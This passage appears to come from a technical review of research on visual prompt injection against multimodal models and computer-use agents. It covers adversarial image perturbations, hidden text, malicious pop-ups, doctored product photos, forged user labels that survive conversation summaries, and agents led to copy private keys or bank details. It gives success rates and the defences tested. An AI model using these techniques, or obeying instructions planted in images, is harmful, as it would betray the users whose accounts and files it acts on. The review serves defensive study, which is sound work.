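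Here $f$ turns an image into a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) describes the leading current methods as versions of this approach that use several surrogate encoders at once. A pattern that works on all of them is more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen.

*Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents CrossInject, an attack that combines such a perturbation with added text. An instruction has no natural appearance, so the attacker first rewrites it as a scene. For example, a request to polish some prose becomes a person polishing his words in an empty room. The attacker then has an image generator draw the scene and perturbs the user's picture to match the drawing. The attacker also plants the instruction as text in a document or web page that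 the agent reads, and adds computed text to the user's own command.

The attack targeted a recipe assistant and a poetry assistant, each run on two open models, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-vision, making four assistants in all. In the best case, the recipe assistant on Qwen2-VL carried out an unrelated sentiment-analysis task 97 per cent of the time, compared with 25.3 per cent for a plain instruction. Most of that gain came from the text, since the rate was still 69 per cent with the perturbation removed. On average across the four assistants, the image contributed about 18 percentage points, while random noise of the same size contributed nothing. An older method that relied on the image alone scored 0 per cent in every test. The perturbation therefore seems to reinforce an instruction that is already present as text, but whoever doctored the receipt cannot edit the user's command.

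Wang and colleagues also tested the attack on a small self-driving vehicle by putting a patch on a stop sign. The vehicle disobeyed the sign in 9 out of 10 runs under the full attack and in 4 out of 10 under a plain malicious command. This difference can't be attributed to the image, because there were only ten runs of each and the full attack changed both the sign and the command.

CoTTA, an attack designed for closed models, needs only the image and combines perturbation with hidden text. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) chose a target sentence and perturbed a photograph to match both the sentence's text vector and an image of the printed sentence. They also blended the sentence faintly into the photograph, keeping the total change within 16/255. They report that the faint text does little alone unless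 the user asks about text in the image, but removing it lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 74 to 54 per cent.

Ding and colleagues report that the full method, tested with a request for a caption, succeeded 74 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 53 on GPT-5, 81 on Gemini 2.5 and 7 on Claude 4.5. Another language model scored the similarity between the output and the target sentence, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Ding and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a test of whether the model outputs the exact sentence. The average score on the three vulnerable models was between 0.25 and 0.35, so a typical success did not closely match the target.

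In a second, more impressive test, the users' questions came from a science quiz, and the target was a stock reply meaning that none of the options was right. The success rates were 82 per cent on GPT-4o, 58 on GPT-5, 79 on Gemini 2.5 and 2 on Claude 4.5. For each model, the average similarity to the target nearly equalled the success rate, which suggests that outputs either matched the target almost completely or missed it. However, the target was only a few words long and a natural reply in a quiz.

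### Do perturbations transfer to closed models?

Researchers disagree about this, largely over what counts as success. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) report some of the highest success rates in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They perturbed 1,000 images within 16/255, using five open models as surrogates, and asked commercial models to describe the results in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 described the attacker's target picture instead of the real one in 69.6 per cent of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 77.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 in 82.2 per cent. The average on five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, was 66.7 per cent. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the same effect in the ordinary browser versions of these services, where three commercial models wrote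 about elephants when shown a perturbed picture of a pizza.

Chen and colleagues re-tested perturbation attacks by the strict standard they used for Repeat-After-Me, and hardly any succeeded. ARE, an earlier attack on web agents that matches an image to a target text through four CLIP encoders, scored 0 per cent on all six models. CoTTA reached 10 per cent on one model. Both attacks can only produce the small images that CLIP accepts, so Chen and colleagues built TransferEns, which works at higher resolution and optimises the target output directly on three small open models. It also scored 0 per cent on all six models. Neither ARE nor TransferEns had a limit on the size of the perturbation.

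| Test on closed models | User's request | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, six main models | Describe the image | Caption judged at least 0.5 similar to that of the target picture | 67–82% |
| Ding and colleagues, CoTTA on captions | Describe the image | Output judged more than 0.3 similar to the target sentence | 7–81% |
| Chen and colleagues, CoTTA re-tested | Answer a question about a document | Exact tool call | 0–10% |
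| Chen and colleagues, ARE and TransferEns | Answer a question about a document | Exact tool call | 0% |

These results are compatible. A perturbation built on public encoders can change how a closed model interprets a picture, and if the user asks for a description, that change appears directly in the answer. Triggering a tool call requires more, because a tool call isn't something a picture shows, and the model must produce it with every argument correct instead of answering a clear question. Bailey and colleagues made the same distinction in 2023 between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it.

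Chen and colleagues suggest that exact outputs transfer so badly because there are so many possible outputs. A classifier with $K$ labels has $K$ possible answers, whereas a model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has $N^L$ possible outputs of length $L$. A classifier with 1,000 labels therefore has $10^3$ possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has roughly $10^{103}$ possible outputs the length of a 20-token command.

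The count alone doesn't prove much. It is the same when the attacker has the model's weights, yet Bailey and colleagues got an exact sentence 99 per cent of the time. It is also the same for visible text, yet some lines that Chen and colleagues developed against Claude also worked on GPT-5.5. Whatever blocks transfer must involve how a perturbation depends on the model it came from.

Longer targets are probably harder to transfer to a new model because the probabilities of their tokens multiply. If a transferred perturbation gives each target token a 90 per cent chance once the earlier tokens are in place, a one-token answer succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but a 30-token command succeeds only $0.9^{30} \approx 4$ per cent of the time. An experiment by Bailey and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They optimised one image on two models together, with success rates of 99.8 and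 80.6 per cent, but it never produced the target sentence on a third model. Yet the loss on the third model fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. If that is an average per token, as is usual, the probability of a typical target token rose from below 1 per cent to between 2 and 5 per cent, which is still far too low to produce a whole sentence. CoTTA's good results with a very short reply are also consistent with this explanation, although no one has varied the length of the target while holding everything else fixed.

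Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a different explanation. Two models can compute the same function while storing information differently inside. Let the first turn an input into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and output $w \cdot \phi(x)$, and let the second use a rotated copy of the same vector, with its weights rotated to match. Any change to the input affects both models equally. If an attacker instead adds the most damaging change to the first model's internal vector and then applies the same change to the second model's, the fraction of the effect that survives averages, in absolute size, about

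$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4096$ that is about 1.2 per cent, and half the time it pushes the wrong way. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image is more like this kind of internal change, because the language model receives it as vectors rather than words. In their experiments, computed text transferred between vision-language models, with success rates up to 100 per cent, while images transferred only between models whose internal vectors for images were already similar.

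A random rotation is an extreme assumption, and the high rates Jia and colleagues report show that encoders from different companies have much in common. What they share may be enough to convey "elephant" but not a command, whose effect also depends on how each language model uses its visual tokens. Chen and colleagues mention other possible causes, including differences in how models split text into tokens and format a conversation. Nobody has yet separated these causes.

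The re-test doesn't rule out transfer. With 100 cases per model, a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent could produce no successes. The surrogates in TransferEns were small, with 3 to 4 billion parameters each, and a larger or more varied set might do better.

### Who is exposed

Users of open-weight models are currently the most exposed to attacks that dictate an exact output, because anyone can download the weights and run the optimisation. Bailey and colleagues point out that many applications run on such models. If an assistant uses a public model without changes, an attacker has most of what the optimisation requires, even if the assistant's own code is secret. The most reliable figures come from 2023 models. Newer open models may need larger perturbations, but their weights are just as available.

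Companies often train a public model further on their own data, and the resulting model can inherit some of its weakness. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found almost no transfer. The exceptions were models that started from identical weights, where images still partly worked after one model was trained further. These were jailbreaks, so the result is only suggestive for injection. Sharing a family name is not enough for transfer, since TransferEns used small Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models as surrogates and still scored 0 per cent on larger models from those families.

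Perturbations pose a different risk to users of closed models. On current evidence, an outsider who adds an invisible pattern to a receipt is unlikely to make Claude or GPT-5.5 send a bank statement, but has a fair chance of making the model describe the receipt as something else.

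## How does a misread screen become a wrong action?

A browser agent decides what to click by looking at the page, so a picture that changes which product looks right to it can also change which product it buys. The agent can therefore do damage without writing an exact command to an email tool. But the attack has to get through every piece of ordinary software between the picture and the purchase, and there are several.

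### From a page to a click

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from a misread screen to a wrong action through the code of real agents. One test request is for a cheap guitar in a bright colour. Suppose the page shows four guitars and an advert, and the third guitar is the best match.

| Stage | In the example | What can go wrong | What can stop an attack |
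|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the page | The harness takes a screenshot | Pictures and text from strangers come in with everything else | A record of which regions third parties supply |
| List the elements | It labels the guitars A to D and the advert's button E | The attacker's item gets a label like any other, and the list may omit where a button leads | Link destinations in the list, or labels that an attacker can't predict |
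| Let the model choose | The model writes some reasoning and then "click C" | A planted instruction or a doctored photograph changes C to something else | A separate check that the action fits the user's task |
| Parse the answer | A program keeps "click" and "C" and discards the rest | Sound reasoning can come with a wrong click | Strict formats, and a block on dangerous commands |
| Execute the click | The browser clicks the third guitar | The page has changed, or the action can't be undone | A fresh look at the page, a request for confirmation, or limited permissions |

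Agents differ at the second stage. Some draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, and some take the list from the page's code. Others have no list, and the model outputs the screen coordinates to click.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the later stages as three functions:

$$y_t = M(I_t \oplus \delta,\ b,\ h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

The model $M$ receives the user's task $b$, the history $h_t$ and the screenshot $I_t$ with the attacker's patch $\delta$ pasted into it. From these it produces the text $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns the text into an action $a_t$, and the computer $T$ carries out the action, changing its state from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. The attacker controls only $\delta$ but wants the computer to reach a particular state $E$, such as one in which it is sending out a stolen file.

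### One picture, many authors

A browser tracks where each part of a page comes from. An advert usually sits in its own frame, and a rule called the same-origin policy stops a script from one site reading another site's data. A screenshot loses these boundaries. The user's half-written message, the site's own Buy button and a third party's advert become one image, and then one sequence of visual tokens. The advert may contain a convincing drawing of a Buy button.

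As Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, a screenshot also doesn't show the address behind a button, which is in the page's code. A "Continue" button that opens the next page looks exactly like one that downloads malware.

Some models detect injections much less accurately in screenshots than in text. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, dropped from 78.43 on text to 37.53 on screenshots. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score fell far less, from 83.23 to 78.70.

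The hidden-text weakness that Chaikin and Sahib found in the Comet browser arose at the capture stage, because Comet passed text from the screenshot to the model without separating it from the user's question. They demonstrated it with faint light blue text on a yellow background. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, but gave no success rate. The attack was even easier in another browser, Fellou, because the user only had to ask it to visit a website. Fellou then sent the page's visible text to its model, where that text could override the user's request.

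The same-origin policy doesn't help here, because the assistant acts with the user's logins and can open the bank's website. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and start it only when the user explicitly asks.

### Telling the agent what to do

An attacker can target the model's choice by telling the agent to do something or by making one item look like the best way to complete its existing task.

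Pop-ups are the simplest way to tell an agent what to do. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, put them on the screens of agents doing desktop and web tasks. Each pop-up had a heading that summarised the user's own task, an instruction to click at a given place, and a fake OK button. Agents running five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clicked the pop-up in 86 per cent of the steps where one appeared. Those models are long superseded, so the rate is history, but the researchers also varied the pop-ups to find out what made them work. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo on desktop tasks, working from screenshots alone:

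| Pop-up | Steps in which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Original design | 93.3% |
| Virus warning as the heading | 90.0% |
| "Advertisement" in place of "OK" | 66.5% |
| Heading guessed from what was on the screen | 53.9% |
| Instruction without coordinates | 11.3% |
| Blank | 2.4% |

The blank pop-up shows that the text attracted the click, not the box. The attack needed coordinates, probably because models of that time were bad at locating things on a screen. That weakness would have protected them by accident. The attack also worked better when the attacker knew the user's task, especially on web tasks. There, GPT-4o clicked 62.1 per cent of the time when the heading summarised the real task and 8.0 per cent when the attacker had to guess it.

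In one case, the agent's written reasoning was entirely correct and it planned to click the "From" field on an airline's website, but the pop-up still shifted the coordinates of its click. A defence that checks only the reasoning would miss this. A low rate per step can also add up over a task. In one variant, the agent clicked the pop-up in only 10.4 per cent of steps, but at least once in 44 per cent of tasks.

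Zhang, Yu and Yang counted only clicks. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents carried out harmful tasks. Its 306 test cases used copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. In each case, a pop-up, chat message or email openly told the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a file of bank details and copying them into a form. Three language models judged, by majority vote, whether the agent had attempted the task and whether it had completed it. The table gives both rates in per cent, attempted first, for four of the eight agents.

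| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, whole computer | 5.6 / 4.4 | 17.8 / 12.2 | 1.1 / 0 | 53.9 / 51.3 | 46.2 / 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |

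These rates are also dated, and they are weaker evidence about images than they seem, because the injected words were also in the page's code, where the browser agents could read them as text. Sonnet 3.7 did far worse on the three websites in the browser-only harness than in Anthropic's own, which added protections against injection. But the two harnesses ran different test cases, so the protections may not explain the whole gap.

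The finding most likely to last is that the agent's response to an injected instruction depended on the user's task. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the injected task in 96.67 per cent of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in 16.67 per cent when the user had asked for a summary. Sending a message looks normal when the task is to reply, but odd when it is to summarise. This is a problem for any defence that checks whether an action fits the user's task, because the agent is most likely to follow the injected instruction when the harmful action fits best.

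Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used pop-ups without openly harmful text. The pop-ups asked the agent to prove it was human, sign in again or allow notifications, and the harm came from the page the button led to. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, 540 times with screenshots alone and 540 times with a list of elements as well. They counted a diversion when the agent reached the attacker's page, an engagement when it clicked or typed something there, and a compromise when it downloaded the file, granted the permission or typed into the sign-in form. With no defence in place, the agent was compromised in 92.0 per cent of runs with screenshots alone and 89.3 per cent with the list.

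The list presumably helped so little because it gave each button's label but not its destination. The standard for a compromise was also fairly loose, since any text typed into the sign-in form counted, even if it wasn't a real password. Still, these pop-ups gave no coordinates, so any protection agents once got from inaccurate clicking is gone, at least for this model.

In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) dictated the agent's next action without any readable text. Their attacker is an advertiser or merchant who controls a region of about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 1,280 × 720 screenshot. An image generator redraws the picture in that region, and a search using the model's weights steers it towards a version that triggers the attacker's chosen action. This is much like how the perturbations in the previous section work. In one example, the user asks the agent to add *The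 Wire* to a watchlist, while the attacker wants it to click a button in an advert.

One study tested 163 tasks on SeeAct, an agent that first describes its next action in words and then matches the description to an element on the page. Four open models described the attacker's action in 95.0 to 98.3 per cent of cases, and in 70.2 to 97.2 per cent they also matched it to the right element. On OpenClaw, an agent system that chooses its action in a single step, the attack succeeded in 98.5 per cent of cases. An ordinary written instruction in the same region succeeded at both of SeeAct's steps in only 3.7 to 16.0 per cent of cases.

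The attacker in these tests had the full screenshot in which each image would appear, while a real advertiser would rarely know the rest of the screen so exactly. Each image also took about an hour to compute. The tests used stored screenshots, so they measure only which action the agent chose. In a study with 30 people, participants compared MIRAGE's screens with those of other attacks and picked MIRAGE's as the malicious one in 22 of 300 comparisons. Most of the other attacks put visible text on the screen, so the comparison favored MIRAGE.

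### Making one item the best match

An attack of the second kind contains no instruction for a filter to detect. When the user asks for a guitar, the agent does buy one, so its action fits the task, but it buys the wrong guitar.

Such an attack can be as simple as a false label. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) tested a GPT-5 shopping agent with three packs of Diet Pepsi and drew fake bestseller badges into the photograph of the pack the agent normally preferred least. The page's text, ratings and layout stayed the same. Other attacks compute changes to the image, as in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which alters a product photograph so that agents running four open-weight models pick that product from a grid.

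The most thorough test is WebMirage, an attack by Han and colleagues (unrelated to MIRAGE). They started from the problem that the model answers with a label, and the label for the attacker's guitar may change from B to D between visits if the shop reorders its listings. An earlier attack, Chameleon (unrelated to the image-scaling attack of the same name), trained its picture to produce one fixed label, which belongs to a different guitar when the order changes.

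WebMirage rebuilds the page many times while computing the picture, and each time aims for whatever label the attacker's item has:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(I(v+\delta,\ k,\ z),\ q_k,\ y_k\big)\Big]$$

Here $v$ is the product photograph, $\delta$ is the change to it, $k$ is its position on the page, and $z$ is the set of photographs around it. Together they determine the screenshot $I$. The prompt $q_k$ contains the list of elements for that arrangement, and $y_k$ is the answer that selects the attacker's item. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as that answer becomes more likely, and the attacker minimises the average loss over many arrangements.

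Han and colleagues also analysed each agent's code to find which words of the model's answer reach the browser. SeeAct, for example, searches the answer for an element's letter and an action, and discards the reasoning. Targeting only the words the agent uses cut the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5 and raised the success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 per cent. Long targets are therefore harder to make a model produce even when the attacker has its weights, and they also seem to transfer badly to new models.

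The researchers tested WebMirage on 2,250 tasks, 1,710 of them on 13 public websites and the rest in a sandbox. They swapped the picture inside their own browser, so no real shopper saw the altered one. They kept only tasks that the agent normally completed without choosing the attacker's item, and counted a success only when the browser clicked that item. Across four agent set-ups, WebMirage succeeded in 91.9 per cent of cases on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for Chameleon, the best earlier method.

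On the public websites, SeeAct chose the attacker's item in 90.0 per cent of tasks and carried 86.9 per cent through to the wrong purchase, booking or choice of provider, so later steps rarely corrected the wrong choice. When a run failed after that point, the cause was usually a login page, a pop-up or a loading error, and the agent itself went off course in only 9.4 per cent of those failures. A shop owner would not easily notice the doctored picture, because agents chose it in no more than 3 per cent of cases where it was irrelevant to the request.

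The attack required white-box access to the agent's code and to older open models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. Pictures computed on one model worked 81.2 to 93.5 per cent of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5 to 23.8 per cent of the time on models from other families. The result therefore applies to people who run agents on open models, and is weak evidence about Claude or GPT. A picture that filled 10 per cent of the screen worked 97.4 per cent of the time, compared with 62.8 per cent for one that filled 2 per cent.

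As a defence at the listing stage, Han and colleagues gave every element a new random six-character label at each step, so that an attacker couldn't design a fixed picture around a predictable answer. Attack success on shopping tasks fell from 93.8 to 11.7 per cent, but the agents' accuracy on clean pages also fell, from 100 to 15.9 per cent, presumably because these older models couldn't handle such labels. Newer models might, but nobody has yet tested whether the defence would still work with them. Compressing every product picture as a JPEG reduced accuracy only to 89.3 per cent, but 75.2 per cent of attacks still succeeded.

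### What gets past the parser

An agent needs only one letter to express a click on the wrong guitar. Getting it to open a terminal and run a command requires several steps to go right, and AgentHijack measures how many attacks fail along the way. Liu and colleagues set 15 attack goals, including copying a private key, changing a settings file and stopping a service. They combined each goal with two web pages, four harmless user tasks and five open models, for a total of 600 cases. The attacker's patch was 700 × 500 pixels, and they computed it separately for each model using that model's weights.

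The study counted success in three ways across 600 cases. In 507 (84.5 per cent), the model's text contained the complete target command. In 282 (47.0 per cent), the parser recognised the output as the target action. In 122 (20.3 per cent), a check of the computer afterwards found the damage, such as a copied key or a stopped service. The counts below are out of 120 for each model.

| Model | Command in the text | Action recognised | Damage done |
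|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |

UI-TARS did no damage, although a test that examined only the text would rank it as the most dangerous of the five models. Qwen3.5-4B caused over half the damage, so the overall rate of 20.3 per cent depends heavily on the choice of models.

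The parser explains only part of the first drop. Liu and colleagues describe the first rate as an offline measure and the second as an online one, and on a live page, rendering, cropping and compression all alter the patch before the model receives it. The patch's success also depended on its position. In a separate check, it worked in 11 of 12 attempts at the position they had computed it for, and in none of 96 attempts across eight other positions. WebMirage avoids this weakness by training on many positions.

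Much of the remaining loss came from basic errors by the agents. Aguvis wrote explanations or broken fragments where the parser needed a command, EvoCUA kept inspecting the page, and UI-TARS misclicked. Such errors also disrupt legitimate tasks, so developers are working to remove them, and a more reliable agent may well carry out more of the attacks. The two Qwen models offer slight evidence to the contrary, since the larger one did less damage. The user tasks also made the attacks easier, because all four already involved opening a terminal.

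In one successful run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for. As with the café receipt, the user would have seen a finished task. Liu and colleagues suggest special checks on terminal commands, file copying and changes to settings, and either user confirmation or a sandbox for anything that modifies the system. They didn't test these measures.

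### When the page changes before the click

An agent can also click the wrong thing when the model has made no mistake, because the page can change while the model is thinking. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advert loads late and covers the spot that the agent has already decided to click. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) reports that the delay is more than three seconds for desktop agents, which is long enough for an attacker to exploit if they control the page and can time the change.

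Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one type of screen change. Agents that click at coordinates failed when the layout moved. Agents that click a particular element in the page's code often avoided this problem, because the click either reaches the same element in its new place or fails. Targeting an element doesn't help when it stays in place but its content changes. An agent told to buy a ticket for no more than $600 may see a price of $500 and decide to buy, then pay $700 because the price changed before it clicked.

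Their remedy is to monitor the page while the model processes it and check for changes immediately before the click, which shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second. The monitor cancels the action if it records any change, so a rotating advert could interrupt the agent constantly. The desktop version compares a fresh screenshot with the old one in several ways to ignore harmless movement such as a blinking cursor. Both checks confirm only that the page has not changed since the model received it, so a page that was deceptive from the start will pass.

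## How does an image affect later turns of the same conversation?

An image normally stays in the context after the first answer. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness must resend the whole conversation each time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. According to Anthropic's guide to image input, Claude can access every image from earlier turns. If the user moves on from the café receipt to train times, the input still includes the receipt's 1,600 visual tokens.

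### Two routes to a later answer

Let $q_i$ be the user's message at turn $i$, $y_i$ the model's answer, and $x$ an image sent with the first message. The history $h_i$ contains all the earlier messages and answers, $q_1, y_1, \dots, q_{i-1}, y_{i-1}$. Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, write the probability of an answer of $L$ tokens as

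$$p(y_i \mid h_i, q_i, x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_{i,l} \mid h_i,\ q_i,\ y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,l-1},\ x)$$

The image appears in every factor, however large $i$ is. The earlier answers appear too, inside $h_i$, and the model wrote each of them with the image in view. Holding the user's messages fixed and averaging over everything the model might have answered earlier gives

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \sum_{y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}} \underbrace{p(y_i \mid h_i, q_i, x)}_{\text{direct route}}\ \underbrace{\prod_{j<i} p(y_j \mid h_j, q_j, x)}_{\text{written route}}$$

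An image affects the model's next answer both directly and through what the model has already written about it. If the harness deletes the image before the next turn, this removes only the direct effect, because whatever the image contributed to earlier answers stays in the context.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, tested how strong the written route is on its own. Each question came with two similar images that had different answers. After the model reasoned about one image, the researchers replaced it with the other and asked the model to reconsider, with its old reasoning still in the context. They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for each image alone, so a model that repeated its old answer was relying on the old text. The table shows three of the 16 models.

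| Model | Old answer, no image | Old answer, new image in view | Correct answer, new image in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 97.2% | 39.8% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 92.7% | 4.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (thinking) | 53.3% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Given only the old text, the 16 models repeated the old answer 53.3 to 97.2 per cent of the time. When the new image was also present, the rate was 4.4 to 53.9 per cent, so a new image reduces the influence of the old text but doesn't eliminate it.

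The model's observations affected its later answers much more than its stated conclusion did. When Fan and colleagues deleted the sentences that described the old image, the rate of old answers fell by 62.6 percentage points more than when they deleted the same amount of other text. Deleting only the final answer hardly changed the models' preferences. The old text also still had some influence on models that had corrected themselves. In these cases, the researchers deleted the new observations that supported the correct answer and let the model continue with the image still in view. It returned to the old answer 69.0 per cent of the time, compared with 7.2 per cent for a model that had never had the old reasoning in its context.

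Models clearly rely on text once the image is gone, but when both are present, the balance seems to depend on the model and on what the text covers. In *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026), seven models answered questions correctly 73.2 per cent of the time, while answers derived from their own descriptions of the images were correct 88.1 per cent of the time. Giving the models these descriptions along with the image raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, because they gave little weight to descriptions that disagreed with their first answer. When the decision no longer rested on the image, they followed the descriptions 99.7 per cent of the time. In *Query-Dependent Use of Generated Descriptions for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had the opposite problem. Its accuracy on one benchmark fell from 61.2 to 51.3 per cent when its own general caption accompanied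 the image, because it relied on the caption for details it could have read from the picture.

### How a stranger's words become the model's own

Suppose the model ignored the extra line on the receipt and correctly answered £23.40. The user then asks the model to type out the full receipt for an expenses claim. An accurate transcript includes the extra line, so from then on the context contains it twice, once in the picture and once as text in the model's own answer.

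| Stage | Form of the extra line | Apparent source |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Visual tokens | The user, who uploaded it |
| Transcript | Ordinary text | The model |
| Careful summary | A note that the receipt contained a request to forward a bank statement | The receipt |
| Careless summary | An unfinished task: forward the bank statement | The user, by implication |

Once a model transcribes an instruction from an image, a text filter can find it, provided that the filter checks the model's answers as well as incoming material. But the instruction has lost its provenance, the record of where it came from and how far to trust that source. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude complied more often with harmful prompts given as typed text than with those given as images. If the same holds for text that a model has transcribed itself, transcription would also strengthen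 a weak attack.

Some harnesses then remove the image and keep only the text. The agent in *Train the Agent, Not the Expert* (2026), which uses several tools for visual tasks, keeps only the most recent image a tool returned. Its harness replaces the other images with placeholders and prompts the model to continue from the descriptions in the conversation. The agent can still pass an old image to a tool by name, but its own reasoning about that image depends on those descriptions.

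According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, its service can replace the older turns of a long conversation with a summary that Claude writes, and developers can choose to keep the most recent turns word for word. If the replaced turns include a photograph of a receipt, Claude no longer has the photograph or the transcript that showed which words were printed on it. Later answers then depend on how the summary describes the extra line on the receipt. If the harness saves the summary to a lasting store, later sessions may depend on that description too.

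Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, measured how often coding agents lose track of a source in this way. The experiments used text files and web pages, not images. The harnesses of five open-source agents turn the conversation into one string before summarising it, with plain-text labels to show who wrote each part. When a file the agent read contained a forged approval with an imitation of the user's label, the summary recorded it as the user's own instruction in 87 to 100 per cent of runs, with 15 runs per harness. The rate was 0 per cent for four other harnesses, which pass each message's role to the summariser in a separate field that an attacker's text can't change.

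The forged label accounted for most of the effect. In one of the vulnerable harnesses, the summary attributed the attacker's words to the user in 87 per cent of cases with the label and 6 per cent without it. A summary would therefore probably attribute the line on the café receipt to the receipt, or omit it, unless the line's author had imitated such a label and the model had transcribed it. When a summary does attribute a forged instruction to the user, the instruction can affect an agent's plans almost as much as a genuine one. In a test, 92 per cent of plans avoided certain files after a forged instruction to leave them alone, compared with 98 per cent after a genuine instruction and 6 per cent after none. Summarising the conversation five times in a row didn't remove the forgery.

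A written summary can also carry warnings into later turns. When Dabirsiaghi ran the whole attack in a live agent, the agent executed the attacker's command in only about half the runs. The agent had often inspected the suspicious material and noted its doubts before the harness condensed the conversation, so the summary included those doubts alongside the forged approval.

### Errors that build up without an attacker

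A model can contaminate a conversation by misreading an image that contains no malicious instructions. If it reads the £23.40 total on a receipt as £28.40 and the user asks it to split the bill three ways, it will answer £9.47 instead of £7.80. The arithmetic is correct, so nothing in the second answer reveals the mistake.

Asking the model to confirm the total is a weaker check than an independent second reading, because the model may simply repeat its earlier answer. Suppose it misreads 5 per cent of receipts. Two independent readings would both be wrong on 0.25 per cent of them. If the model repeats its earlier answer 40 per cent of the time, which is about Kimi-VL's rate in the table above, both answers would be wrong on 0.05 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) ≈ 2 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, since a model that misreads a blurred digit is likely to make the same mistake when it reads the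 digit again.

Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*. They put false image descriptions into conversations as if the model had written them, then asked questions about the images. When the questions called for short answers, accuracy fell by at least 31 percentage points in every open model, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 71 to 15 per cent. GPT-4V lost only 8 points under the same conditions and sometimes corrected the false description.

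*MM-Snowball* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six-turn conversations. A simulated user asks ordinary questions about a photograph in the first two turns. The user then assumes something false about it at turn 3, builds on the falsehood at turns 4 and 5, and asks the model to look closely at the image again at turn 6. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 11 models.

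| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62 | 34 | 51 | 14 | 5 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |

The models differed greatly in how well they resisted the falsehood, and size didn't guarantee resistance, since Qwen3-VL-32B scored only 9 per cent at turn 5. Contamination may not explain all of the fall in accuracy, because the questions change from turn to turn and accuracy had already dropped sharply at turn 2, before anyone had said anything false. The recovery at turn 6 is more informative, because it shows that the models could still get the right answer from the image after several turns of ignoring it.

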